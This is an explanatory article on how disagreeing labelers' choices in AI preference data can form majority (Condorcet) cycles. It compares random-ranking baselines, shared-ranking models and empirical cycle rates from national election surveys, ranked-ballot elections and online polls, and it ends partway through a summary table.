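# Annotator disagreement and majority cycles in pooled preference data for AI training

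## How many labelers' choices become one majority preference

Developers train AI language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly on people's judgments of their answers. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and many thousands of these choices steer the model toward the kind of response people picked. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The people who choose are labelers (also called annotators or raters), and sometimes a second AI model chooses in their place.

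Developers have to combine the choices of labelers who disagree. A majority may prefer response A to B, a majority may prefer B to C, and a majority may still prefer C to A, even though no single labeler holds such a circular view. Voting theorists, who study how groups combine individual rankings, call this pattern a majority cycle, or a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who described it in 1785. How developers should train their models depends partly on how common these cycles are among labelers.

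### From single choices to a pool

A typical entry in a preference dataset holds a prompt, the response the labeler preferred and the response the labeler rejected. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating these entries as ground truth, because labelers judge under particular instructions, in a particular culture and often in a hurry, and two reasonable people may disagree. Some interfaces also record how strongly the labeler prefers one response. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, participants compared two responses side by side on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

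In much of this data, only one labeler sees each comparison. One of the datasets used in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) has a single labeler for most comparisons and several for only a small subset. With a single labeler, there are no votes to count, and the pooling is implicit: the training procedure combines choices from different people as though one judge had made them all.

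In other datasets, several labelers judge the same pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes one, MultiPref, that has four judgments per comparison, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. A developer can then keep each response's share of the votes or only the winner. Keeping only the winner erases the difference between a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) keeps both the winner and the share, labeling the response with more than half the votes "chosen" and the other "rejected" and recording the share alongside. Many prominent systems keep only the majority's verdict and treat the rest as noise, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how voting theory applies to AI training.

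Records of each labeler's choices are harder to find. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that dataset builders should publish them, and cites HelpSteer2, which at first included only the mean scores of five annotators and later added the individual scores. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), preference datasets that have several labelers per item and record each labeler's choices separately are still scarce. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, no two participants rate the same item.

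The developer's next step depends on the training target. With a reward model, the developer fits one score per response so that preferred responses score higher, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. With a pooled game-theoretic target, the developer uses no scores and trains the language model toward a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average in pooled comparisons. With per-group models, the developer trains a separate reward model, or a separate version of the language model, for each group of labelers with similar preferences.

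Reward models usually link scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a labeler prefers one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. Equal scores give each response a 50 percent chance, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response about a 73 percent chance. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

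### The pooled preference and the majority relation

For a given prompt and any two candidate responses y and y′, the pooled preference P(y over y′) is the share of all labelers who prefer y to y′. Halpern and colleagues define it equivalently as the probability that a labeler drawn at random from the population prefers y. A labeler who calls the pair a tie counts as half a vote for each response, so P(y over y′) and P(y′ over y) always add up to 1.

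Response y *beats* y′ when P(y over y′) is greater than one half. The majority relation is the full list of which responses beat which. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in the set. A majority cycle is a sequence of responses in which each beats the next and the last beats the first.

The pooled preference leaves out how strongly people feel. An even split can come from a population that is indifferent between two responses, or from one in which half the people strongly prefer the first and half strongly prefer the second. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per labeler is not enough to distinguish these populations.

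### Condorcet's example

The smallest case has three voters and three options, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* sets it out as follows.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 rank A above B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 rank B above C, so B beats C by the same margin. Voters 2 and 3 rank C above A, so C beats A. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative.

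A cycle does not need perfect symmetry between the camps, as Condorcet's own example shows. In the translation by Barnett (2021), in *The French Connection*, the example has 60 voters. Condorcet's description of their preferences implies that 23 rank the candidates ABC (best to worst), 17 BCA, 2 BAC, 10 CAB and 8 CBA. A then beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25.

A majority cycle requires a particular kind of disagreement. A consistent person can agree with one or two of the statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A", but not all three. Miller (2015) therefore notes in *Complexities of Majority Voting* that the majorities in a cycle have no member in common. If more than half the voters agree with each statement, the three shares add up to more than 150 percent, so more than half the voters must agree with two statements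 each. These voters rank the options ABC, BCA or CAB, which follow the same cyclic order from different starting points. They make up 50 of the 60 voters in Condorcet's example.

Strong disagreement alone is therefore not enough to produce a majority cycle. If more than half of the labelers share one ranking, the majority relation matches that ranking, however much the others disagree. Two camps that each hold a single ranking cannot produce a cycle.

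### Inconsistent people, cycles low in the order, and no winner

Discussions of "intransitive preferences" in AI training data often run together three situations that call for different responses.

One source of cycles is a labeler whose own choices are inconsistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten participants judge the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They picked the same side in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. A person with a fixed ranking who slips on one choice in five would show the same rate of agreement (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). If this person judged all three pairs among three responses, slips alone would produce a cycle 16 percent of the time. This figure is rough because it assumes that slips are equally likely on every pair, whereas the study found "slightly better" judgments much less stable than "much better" ones. In a large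 pool, though, such slips usually don't change the majority preference. If 100 labelers all hold the ranking ABC and each slips one time in five, about 80 still choose A over B, 80 B over C, and 80 A over C, so the majority ranking is still ABC, but with smaller margins.

When an AI model stands in for human labelers and is asked the same questions repeatedly, it can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that the model may be switching between several rankings, each of them consistent. The cycle would then appear only when the model's answers are pooled, as it can when the votes of several people are combined.

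A different situation is a cycle among also-rans. Condorcet gave a case with four candidates in which A beats B, C and D, while B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. The majority has no settled opinion about second place, but it has a clear favorite. Miller has a neat version with three voters:

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | v | y | z |
| 2 | y | v | z | x |
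| 3 | z | v | x | y |

Here x, y and z form a cycle, and v beats each of them by two votes to one although nobody ranks it first. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) deliberately builds the same structure into AI training data. Each prompt has four responses. One does best on every criterion, and the other three form a cycle because each pair is judged on a different criterion. The trained models learned to recognize the dominant response before they learned the cycle among the other three. A count of cycles that includes cases like these overstates the problem for anyone who only needs to know which response is best.

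The serious case is a set of responses with no Condorcet winner, where every response loses to some other one. If no pair ties, the set must contain a cycle. A path that moves from each response to one that beats it can always continue, so with finitely many responses it eventually returns to one it has already visited. Halpern and colleagues observe that any method that picks a single response has to break such a cycle somewhere, which means overruling a majority.

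If no pair of responses is tied, every majority cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D do. The same argument shortens longer cycles until only three responses remain. When there are no ties, a search for cycles therefore only needs to check triples. But if A ties with C and B ties with D, the cycle of four contains no cycle of three.

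### Two example panels

Two imaginary panels, the *cyclic panel* and the *two-group panel*, illustrate the difference between a cycle and a plain division of opinion. Each panel has 100 labelers, who all rank the same three responses.

| | Cyclic panel | Two-group panel |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers who rank ABC | 35 | 60 |
| BCA | 30 | 40 |
| CAB | 20 | 0 |
| ACB | 5 | 0 |
| BAC | 5 | 0 |
| CBA | 5 | 0 |
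| **A against B** | 60–40 | 60–40 |
| **B against C** | 70–30 | 100–0 |
| **C against A** | 55–45 | 40–60 |

In the cyclic panel A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so there is no Condorcet winner. C's win over A is the narrowest of the three. If six of the 30 labelers who ranked the options BCA switched to BAC, A would beat both B and C, ending the cycle. In the two-group panel A is the Condorcet winner, with 60 votes to 40 against either rival. The vote between A and B is the same in both panels, so someone who saw only that comparison could not tell which panel produced it.

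The pooled results of all three comparisons do not always determine which rankings the labelers hold. A panel of 30 labelers with the ranking ABC, 40 with BCA, 15 with CAB and 15 with ACB would give exactly the same pooled preferences as the cyclic panel. A method that uses only pooled preferences must treat the two panels alike, though the groups within them differ in size and makeup.

### Why the frequency of cycles matters

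If A scores higher than B, and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C, even if most labelers prefer C to A. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, made this a central reason for replacing reward models with a game-theoretic target. They argued that pooled preferences can be cyclic even when each individual is consistent, and that no reward model can represent a cyclic preference. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, make the same argument against score-based methods for choosing the best AI system for a given task.

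Condorcet's example of three voters proves that majority preferences can form a cycle, but it doesn't show how often they do. Munos and colleagues illustrate the advantage of their method with a population of three types of people in nearly equal numbers, whose preferences were chosen so that the pool forms a cycle. How much this argument for game-theoretic targets matters in practice depends on how often real labelers resemble that population. If cycles are rare, the case for these targets loses its best-known support. Munos and colleagues have other grounds, though, including that a reward model's scores depend on which responses labelers happened to compare.

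They would also make the two-group panel more representative of what developers face. Its majority preferences contain no cycle, and A beats both other responses, but 40 of the 100 labelers think A is the worst of the three.

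## What cycle rate random disagreement would produce

Labelers who ranked the responses at random would still produce some majority cycles, because their votes would sometimes line up as in Condorcet's example. A cycle rate observed in real data is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rate that chance alone would produce.

Voting theorists usually model random disagreement with *impartial culture*, the assumption that each voter draws a ranking independently, with every possible ranking equally likely. This provides a baseline for comparison, though it is not realistic for voters or labelers.

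### Three responses

If three labelers each rank three responses at random, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely combinations. For majorities to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each preference needs at least two votes, or six in total. No labeler can supply more than two of those votes, so each must supply exactly two. This cycle therefore occurs only when one labeler ranks the responses ABC, another BCA and the third CAB. The labelers can hold these rankings in six ways, and the opposite cycle can occur in six more. So 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, which is 1 in 18, or about 5.6 percent.

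The rate rises slightly with panel size, from 6.9 percent with five labelers (540 of 7,776 combinations) to 8.7 percent with 101, and levels off at about 8.8 percent. This limit follows from the correlation between A's results against B and C. A labeler who ranks A above B also ranks A above C two times in three, which gives a correlation of 1/3. In a large pool the vote counts are close to normally distributed, so the chance that A wins both contests is 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π, or 30.4 percent. B and C have the same chance, so there is a Condorcet winner 91.2 percent of the time and a cycle the other 8.8 percent. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, trace the explicit formula for three candidates to the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud, who published it in 1952.

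A bigger panel doesn't make the cycles go away, because impartial culture describes a population split exactly 50–50 on every pair. The population itself has no cycles, and those in a panel arise by chance from who was selected. They persist at any panel size, but the margins shrink as the panel grows. Among 10,000 labelers, each response's share of the vote typically lands within about half a percentage point of 50%.

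Four labelers who each rank three responses cannot produce a majority cycle. A cycle would need three votes for each of its three majorities, or nine in total, but each ranking can supply at most two, so four labelers supply at most eight. Under impartial culture, there is still no Condorcet winner (a response that beats both others) in five cases out of nine, because 2–2 ties are common. The lack of a Condorcet winner in a small, even-numbered panel is therefore weak evidence of a cycle.

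Another way to model ignorance is to treat every division of a large pool among the six rankings as equally likely. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, estimate by simulation that about 6 percent of such divisions are cyclic. The exact figure is 1/16, or 6.25 percent. These cycles exist in the population's preferences, so polling more labelers would only confirm them. Under this model, unlike impartial culture, the labelers' rankings are not independent, because each one gives information about the shares from which all of them are drawn.

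All these figures apply when the same people rank all three responses. If different people judge each pair and have no real preference, the three results are independent coin tosses. Two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles, so the baseline is 25 percent. Jean-Marie Blin used a model of this kind in 1973, and Liu and colleagues criticize it for allowing individuals whose choices fit no ranking. The model does describe one person's preferences poorly, but when each labeler sees only one comparison, as in much preference data, 25 percent is closer to the right baseline than 5.6 or 8.8 percent.

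### Four or more responses

With three responses and an odd number of labelers, a majority cycle occurs exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. With four responses, a cycle can occur even when there is a Condorcet winner, because three responses can form a cycle while the fourth beats each of them. Gehrlein and Lepelley (2011), in *Voting Paradoxes and Group Coherence*, note that Condorcet thought such a cycle didn't matter when only one candidate was to win.

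*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a study of professional designers' rankings of AI-generated images, used simulated random rankings as a baseline. With five labelers and four responses, 21.1 percent of the simulated panels had at least one cycle of three. The chance that no Condorcet winner exists is only 13.9 percent, a large enough difference to make a comparison misleading if the observed rate uses one measure and the baseline uses the other.

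That second figure follows from a counting argument. Four responses with no ties can contain cycles in three arrangements:

- a cycle of three with the fourth response above it, with probability *q*;
- a cycle of three with the fourth response below it, also with probability *q*, since turning every ranking upside down changes nothing under impartial culture;
- a cycle through all four, with probability *s*, which always contains two cycles of three.

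The average number of cycles of three is therefore 2*q* + 2*s*. The last two arrangements have no Condorcet winner, and their combined probability is *q* + *s*, half that average. Four responses form four triples, and with five labelers each triple cycles 6.9 percent of the time. A panel therefore has 0.278 cycles on average, and 13.9 percent of panels have no Condorcet winner. Another 7.2 percent of panels have a cycle but also a response that beats all the others. A developer could therefore easily pick the best response in about a third of the panels that Zhu and colleagues' baseline counts as cyclic.

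Zhu and colleagues interpret a cycle rate above the baseline as a sign of factions and a rate below it as a sign of a weak shared ordering plus individual noise. The second inference is unreliable because the two-group panel has no cycles, even though it consists of two factions that rank A in opposite places.

Robert May's 1971 formula, which Caizergues and colleagues restate, gives the chance that a Condorcet winner exists among n responses when the pool is large. That chance is (n/√π) ∫ exp(−u²) [1 − Φ(u)]ⁿ⁻¹ du, where the integral runs over all real numbers and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The middle column below comes from this formula, and the last column is the number of triples multiplied by 8.8 percent.

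| Responses | Chance of no Condorcet winner | Average number of cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% | 0.09 |
| 4 | 17.5% | 0.35 |
| 5 | 25.1% | 0.88 |
| 10 | 48.9% | 10.5 |
| 20 | 68.1% | 100 |
| 50 | 84.3% | 1,720 |

With ten random responses, the majority has no overall favorite about half the time. The share of triples that cycle stays at 8.8 percent throughout the table, but the number of triples grows with the number of responses. The share of cyclic triples is therefore easier to compare across datasets than the share of prompts with some cycle.

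### A few labelers and very many responses

AI training can have few voters and many candidates, the reverse of a typical election, because a language model can produce any number of responses to one prompt and only a few people will judge them. Garman and Kamien (1968) and DeMeyer and Plott (1970) worked out small examples under impartial culture and conjectured that, for a fixed panel, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls to zero as the number of alternatives grows. May proved this in 1971. He also found that with three voters the chance is about 2.78/√n for large n, where n is the number of alternatives. This is roughly 28 percent with 100 alternatives and 9 percent with 1,000.

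For larger panels, even the order of magnitude of the probability of a Condorcet winner remained unknown for half a century. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, determined it for every odd panel size. With n alternatives, the probability falls in proportion to n^(−2/3) for five voters and n^(−3/4) for seven, and the exponent approaches −1 as the panel grows.

A rough argument gives these exponents. With three labelers, a response loses to any rival ranked above it on two of the three lists. Suppose the response is in the top fraction x of every list. About nx² rivals then rank above it on any given two lists, so it is unbeaten only if x is at most about 1/√n. The chance of ranking that high on all three lists is about n^(−3/2). Any of the n responses could do so, so the chance that one is unbeaten is about n^(−1/2). With five labelers, a rival must rank higher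 on three lists to win, and the same steps give n^(−2/3).

In a paper accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, Liu and colleagues extended these results beyond impartial culture using the Luce model. In this model, every response has a positive weight, and a labeler ranks responses from the top down, picking each one from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. A response with weight 2 ranks above one with weight 1 two-thirds of the time. For any single pair, this is the Bradley-Terry model with the logarithm of the weight as the score. When all the weights are equal, the model reduces to impartial culture.

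Their theorems concern a panel of m ≥ 3 labelers ranking n responses. The labelers draw their rankings independently from the same Luce model, whose weights all lie between two fixed positive numbers, A and B.

- The chance that the panel's majorities contain a cycle is at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Under impartial culture the same constants work for every panel size. Under the general Luce model they depend on m, A and B.
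- The chance of a Condorcet winner falls to zero as n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), apart from logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is half the panel, rounded up. For odd panels this matches Sauermann's rate, and for even ones it is 1/n.

The first result matters for AI training because no reward model can rank responses consistently with cyclic majorities. The second matters because a game-theoretic target based on pooled preferences mixes several responses when there is no Condorcet winner.

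The proof for cycles divides the responses into triples that do not overlap. Under impartial culture, a labeler's ranking is equivalent to giving each response an independent random number and sorting by it, so the orders within different triples are independent. With three labelers, each triple has a 1/18 chance of forming a cycle, so the chance of no cycle among n responses is at most (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋. The chance of a cycle is therefore at least about 50 percent with 36 responses, 85 percent with 100, and 99 percent with 300. Panels of four cannot form a cycle of three responses, so they need a separate argument with blocks of four.

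The bound is loose because it ignores overlapping triples. With four responses, it guarantees only that the cycle rate is at least 5.6 percent, although cycles leave no Condorcet winner in 11.1 percent of cases.

Unequal weights make the guarantee much weaker. Any particular order of three responses then has a probability of at least A²/6B², and the proof requires all m labelers to hold suitable orders at once, so the chance of a cycle is at least 1 − exp[−(A²/6B²)^m (n − 2)/3]. If no weight is more than twice another, three labelers need about 29,000 responses before this formula guarantees even odds of a cycle, and five labelers need about 17 million. Cycles may well appear much sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that they are common at the numbers of responses people actually compare.

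### Why a shared ranking model loses its cycles in large panels

The same model gives the opposite result when the panel grows and the number of responses stays fixed, rather than the reverse as in these theorems. Under the Luce model, the share of the population that prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. The response with the larger weight wins each comparison, so the majority ranks responses by weight and cannot cycle. Liu and colleagues also prove this for populations that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

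When three responses have weights 4, 2 and 1, three labelers drawn from this population produce a cycle 2.5 percent of the time, and 101 labelers almost never do. The cycles in the theorems are sampling errors that occur when small panels misjudge close contests, and with enough responses some contests will always be close enough to misjudge. A single score per response represents the Luce population's true preferences exactly. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models will with high probability fail to capture human preferences therefore holds for the majorities of a small panel, but not for the population from which the panel was drawn, which is usually what a developer wants to learn about.

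Other models of a shared ordering behave the same way. The Mallows model has one reference ranking, and a labeler's ranking is less likely the more swaps of adjacent responses it takes to turn it into the reference. If each swap halves the probability, three labelers ranking three responses produce a cycle 3.1 percent of the time. Caizergues and colleagues note that as the panel grows, the probability that the top response in the reference ranking is the Condorcet winner approaches 1.

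Bounded weights matter more for the second theorem than for the first. They keep quality within a fixed range as the list of responses grows, so the best response has more and more near-equals, any of which may beat it by chance. If instead each response has half the weight of the one before it, three labelers ranking 300 responses still produce a cycle at least 92 percent of the time, because each group of three neighbors has a 2.5 percent chance of forming one. But the first response is the Condorcet winner at least 58 percent of the time, regardless of the list's length. Which case is more realistic depends on the responses. A hundred samples from one model at one setting may well be near-equals. A set that includes a few plainly bad answers has a wider range, though the good answers may still be close in quality.

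The assumption that a handful of people rank a very long list also differs from practice, since labelers typically rank only a few responses, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They leave open what happens when the numbers of labelers and responses grow together, the question a large annotation project would raise. Removing sampling errors can take a very large panel. If a population splits 51–49 on some pair, it takes about 10,000 labelers for the 51% share to be two standard errors above a tie.

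Liu and colleagues show that not every labeler has to be independent. The chance of a Condorcet winner still falls to zero if some labelers hold arbitrary rankings and even coordinate with one another, as long as the rest follow the Luce model independently. The result allows one such labeler in a panel of five and 49 in a panel of 101.

The assumption that everyone draws from one common Luce model is much harder to defend, because it excludes lasting differences between groups. A population made up of several groups, each with its own weights, need not have a transitive majority. Sauermann shows that, with three responses, a Condorcet winner is least likely when labelers draw their rankings independently from a population divided equally among ABC, BCA and CAB. This refutes the voting theorist William Gehrlein's argument that impartial culture was the worst case. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and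 Grofman proved in 2003 that impartial culture is the worst case for three candidates if the population's own majority preferences are transitive.

The chance of a cycle among three responses therefore depends on panel size in quite different ways:

| Population | 3 labelers | 5 labelers | 101 labelers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Luce model, weights 4, 2 and 1 | 2.5% | 2.1% | under 0.1% | 0% |
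| Impartial culture | 5.6% | 6.9% | 8.7% | 8.8% |
| Equal thirds ABC, BCA and CAB | 22.2% | 37.0% | over 99% | 100% |

A panel of three drawn from even the worst possible population has a cycle less than a quarter of the time, and a panel from a population with a clear shared order occasionally has one too, so a single small panel is weak evidence of which kind of population it came from. Sauermann expects real groups to do better than impartial culture, as when friends choose a vacation rental from a long list, because some rentals are better than others and most people can see it.

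## How often cycles appear in elections and polls

Elections and opinion polls offer the most evidence on whether real populations have cyclic majorities, but until recently that evidence was patchy. Most elections record only each voter's first choice, which isn't enough to determine who would win every head-to-head contest. Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, reviewed the studies that had got around this problem and concluded that the practical importance of cycles was still unsettled. Those studies had found 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4 percent. That rate is probably too high, since researchers are more likely to publish when they find a cycle.

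Large electorates sometimes produce cycles. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting in a Large Electorate* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) reports one in a poll that asked Danish voters to compare possible prime ministers two at a time. *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (Song, 2021) describes another, from a 2015 Monmouth University poll, among the top three of four potential candidates for the Republican presidential nomination. But researchers selected these polls because they showed cycles, so the polls can't be used to estimate how often cycles occur.

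### Surveys from 253 national elections

*On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) is the broadest attempt to measure how often cycles occur. It uses post-election surveys from 59 countries between 1996 and 2021, covering 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections and 424,413 respondents. Each respondent rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned these ratings into rankings, so that a respondent who rated party B above party A counted as a vote for B over A, and one who rated them equally counted for neither. They then worked out the winner of every head-to-head contest.

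Only one of the parliamentary and presidential elections, Peru's 2011 presidential election, had a cycle that left it without a Condorcet winner. Four others had a cycle among parties or candidates ranked below the Condorcet winner. Of the 8,099 triples of parties or candidates, 5 (0.06 percent) were cyclic. If respondents had ranked them at random, about 710 would have been cyclic.

A survey is a sample, so Barbaro and Kurella also checked how easily chance could have changed each result. For every election, they drew 10,000 new samples from the original respondents, with replacement, and looked for cycles in each. In Peru's presidential election, 73.9 percent of the new samples had no cycle. When they weighted the respondents to correct for groups the survey had underrepresented, none of the 10,000 samples had a cycle, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7 percent.

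Most of the other elections passed this test easily, though the results were a little less uniform than the article suggests. The article highlights two parliamentary elections, Peru's in 2011 and Iceland's in 2003, where about 18 and 11 percent of the new samples were cyclic. The full table, in *Electronic supplementary material to 'On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox'* (2025), has eight elections above 4 percent, including Hong Kong's in 2012 and Latvia's in 2018. Weighting can also raise the share of cyclic samples, as it did for Croatia's 2007 election, from 1.2 to 11.4 percent.

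The surveys therefore can't rule out a cycle in a handful of these elections. Finding no firm case in 253 elections also wouldn't prove that the true rate is zero. If each election had an independent 1.2 percent chance of a cycle, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of finding none. The study does rule out a rate close to that for random rankings. If the rankings had been random, about a third of the elections would have lacked a Condorcet winner, given the six or seven options typical of these surveys.

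Song reached a similar result with ratings of individual politicians. Since 1977, the German Politbarometer survey has asked people to score leading politicians from −5 to 5. Song checked every triple of politicians in 1,022 of these surveys, which averaged 930 respondents and 10.6 politicians each. Of the 181,579 triples, 206 (0.113 percent) were cyclic. The same politicians recur from month to month, so the triples are far from independent, but the rate is again a small fraction of what random rankings would produce.

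### Why a shared political line prevents cycles

Barbaro and Kurella's explanation is that voters' rankings roughly follow an ideological line. Suppose there are three parties, Left, Middle and Right, and everyone prefers parties closer to their own position. Left-wing and right-wing voters both rank Middle second, and voters near the center rank it first, so nobody ranks it last.

If no voter ranks Middle last, a cycle is impossible. If Left beats Middle, Middle beats Right and Right beats Left, some voters must belong to both the first and last of these majorities, and those voters rank Middle last. A cycle in the other direction also needs voters who rank Middle last. Voting theorists call rankings that fit a line in this way *single-peaked*. As *Map of Elections* (2024) notes, they guarantee a Condorcet winner when the number of voters is odd. When it is even, they guarantee only an option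 that no other option beats, and it may tie with some.

In large surveys, some voters always rank the middle party last, so the chance of a cycle depends on how many do and how large the majorities are. If 60 percent of voters prefer A to B and 55 percent prefer C to A, at least 15 percent must hold the ranking CAB. The cyclic panel has both of these majorities, and 20 of its 100 labelers hold that ranking. Barbaro and Kurella's informal condition, that voters rank the middle option last less often than either of the other two, makes cycles less likely but doesn't rule them out. The cyclic panel meets it, since 25 labelers rank B last, against 35 for A and 40 for C.

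People whose preferences fit a single line can still disagree. The two-group panel's preferences fit one perfectly, with B in the middle. Barbaro and Kurella use the same 60–40 split to show how two sensible voting rules can pick different winners. A is the Condorcet winner, but B wins under the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. In their surveys, the Borda winner was also the Condorcet winner 93.4 percent of the time.

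To test the explanation, Barbaro and Kurella compared 1.76 million ratings with how far each party stood from the respondent on a left–right scale. Ratings fell as the distance grew, and distance alone accounted for about half of the variation. The estimates suggest that this effect varies significantly between elections, although Barbaro and Kurella say it does not. The average slope is −2.32, and its standard deviation across elections is about 1.65, so ideology must matter much less in some places than in others.

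One line is also too simple to describe most of these electorates. Barbaro and Kurella needed three underlying factors to account for people's ratings in 49 percent of elections, and two in another 34 percent. With more than one dimension, the guarantee no longer holds, and a theorem Richard McKelvey published in 1979 shows that cycles can then run through the whole space of possible policies.

Elections, however, offer voters a few parties rather than every possible policy. Song describes a model in which voters' ideal positions follow a normal distribution in any number of dimensions. The points equally far from two candidates form a boundary between their supporters, and the side that contains the center of the distribution holds more than half the voters. The candidate closer to the center therefore wins every contest, and majorities rank the candidates by distance from the center. Cycles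 vanish in a large electorate of this kind, even when opinion has several dimensions, because opinion is roughly symmetric around a center.

Song's own data suggest that cycles are also rare because some politicians are more popular than others. Among 41,512 pairs whose median scores differed, the politician with the lower median won the head-to-head contest only 213 times, and never when the gap was more than one point. A single number for each politician thus predicts nearly all the majorities. This explanation may be more relevant to chatbot responses, which seldom have an obvious left and right but often differ in quality in ways most people notice.

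### Narrow margins in Germany and the Netherlands

A few votes can reverse a close contest without creating a cycle. In Barbaro and Kurella's survey for the 2013 German election, 799 respondents preferred the Christian Democrats to the Social Democrats and 772 preferred the reverse. The Social Democrats came out ahead in about a quarter of the new samples, but no sample had a cycle because the Christian Democrats' lead over the Greens was too large to disappear by chance.

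The closest race among three parties was in the Netherlands in 2017, between the left-wing GroenLinks, the centrist D66 and the conservative VVD. The survey had 938 respondents, many of whom rated two of the parties equally.

| Contest | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| D66 against GroenLinks | 309 | 274 | 35 |
| D66 against VVD | 342 | 327 | 15 |
| VVD against GroenLinks | 376 | 368 | 8 |

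D66 is the Condorcet winner, although it took only 12 percent of the actual vote and finished fourth. A cycle would arise most easily if the two smallest margins reversed, so that VVD beat D66 and GroenLinks beat VVD. VVD would have to gain on D66 while losing ground to GroenLinks. But of the 327 respondents who prefer VVD to D66, 253 also prefer VVD to GroenLinks, and only 50 rank the parties GroenLinks, VVD, D66. VVD will therefore usually do better against both rivals in a sample that happens to include more of its supporters.

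Barbaro and Kurella argue that a cycle would take 16 more respondents, all with that last ranking, and that the chance of this is practically zero. Their table shows cycles in 0.01 percent of the new samples for this election, which seems too low. A new sample replaces all 938 respondents rather than adding 16, so both margins can move by dozens of votes. About 2 percent of samples drawn from the published counts for these three parties contain a cycle.

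Their main point still holds after the correction. If the three contests were unrelated, margins this small would produce cycles in about 13 percent of samples. The structure of people's preferences reduces that to about 2 percent, even in the closest three-party race in the study. The likelihood of cycles in preference data therefore depends on which rankings people hold as well as on the margins.

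### Ranked ballots from real elections

Survey respondents rate how much they like each party, which is not quite the same as choosing between them. Where voters rank the candidates on the ballot, researchers can count the head-to-head contests directly. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, did this for 1,936 elections while testing a new voting method. All 328 Australian elections had a Condorcet winner, as did 536 of the 538 American ones (including 28 votes for officers of the American Psychological Association).

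The Scottish figure is slightly lower, with a Condorcet winner in 1,056 of 1,070 local council elections, or 98.7 percent. Two of the 14 exceptions appear to involve ties, which leaves about 12 cycles, or 1.1 percent of elections. The electorates are much smaller than the American ones. *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026), which also covers 1,070 Scottish ward elections, reports a median of 4,863 voters and a minimum of 661.

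In both American exceptions, one contest in the cycle was very close. In a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis with about 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters who ranked Worlobah just above Arab had swapped them, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 school board race in Oakland, the margins were 557, 299 and 46, and 24 such swaps would have produced a Condorcet winner. A developer who found a cycle like these among labelers could reasonably treat the closest contest as a tie.

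### Small groups and online polls

Online polls look very different. The Condorcet Internet Voting Service (CIVS) is a free website where anyone can set up a ranked poll. Todd and Volić analyzed 22,309 CIVS polls and found a Condorcet winner in only 73.62 percent. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025) got nearly the same result from the same data release in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, and also counted polls from a second website, Stable Voting.

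| Source | Elections or polls | Average voters | Average options | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American ranked ballots | 538 | 70,794 | 5 | 0.4% |
| Australian ranked ballots | 328 | 48,475 | 6 | 0% |
| PrefLib political elections | 364 | 44,578 | 8.9 | 0.3% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 5,125 | 7 | 1.3% |
| CIVS polls | 22,477 | 27 | 9.8 | 26.9% |
| Stable Voting polls | 974 | 9 | 4.8 | 21.0% |

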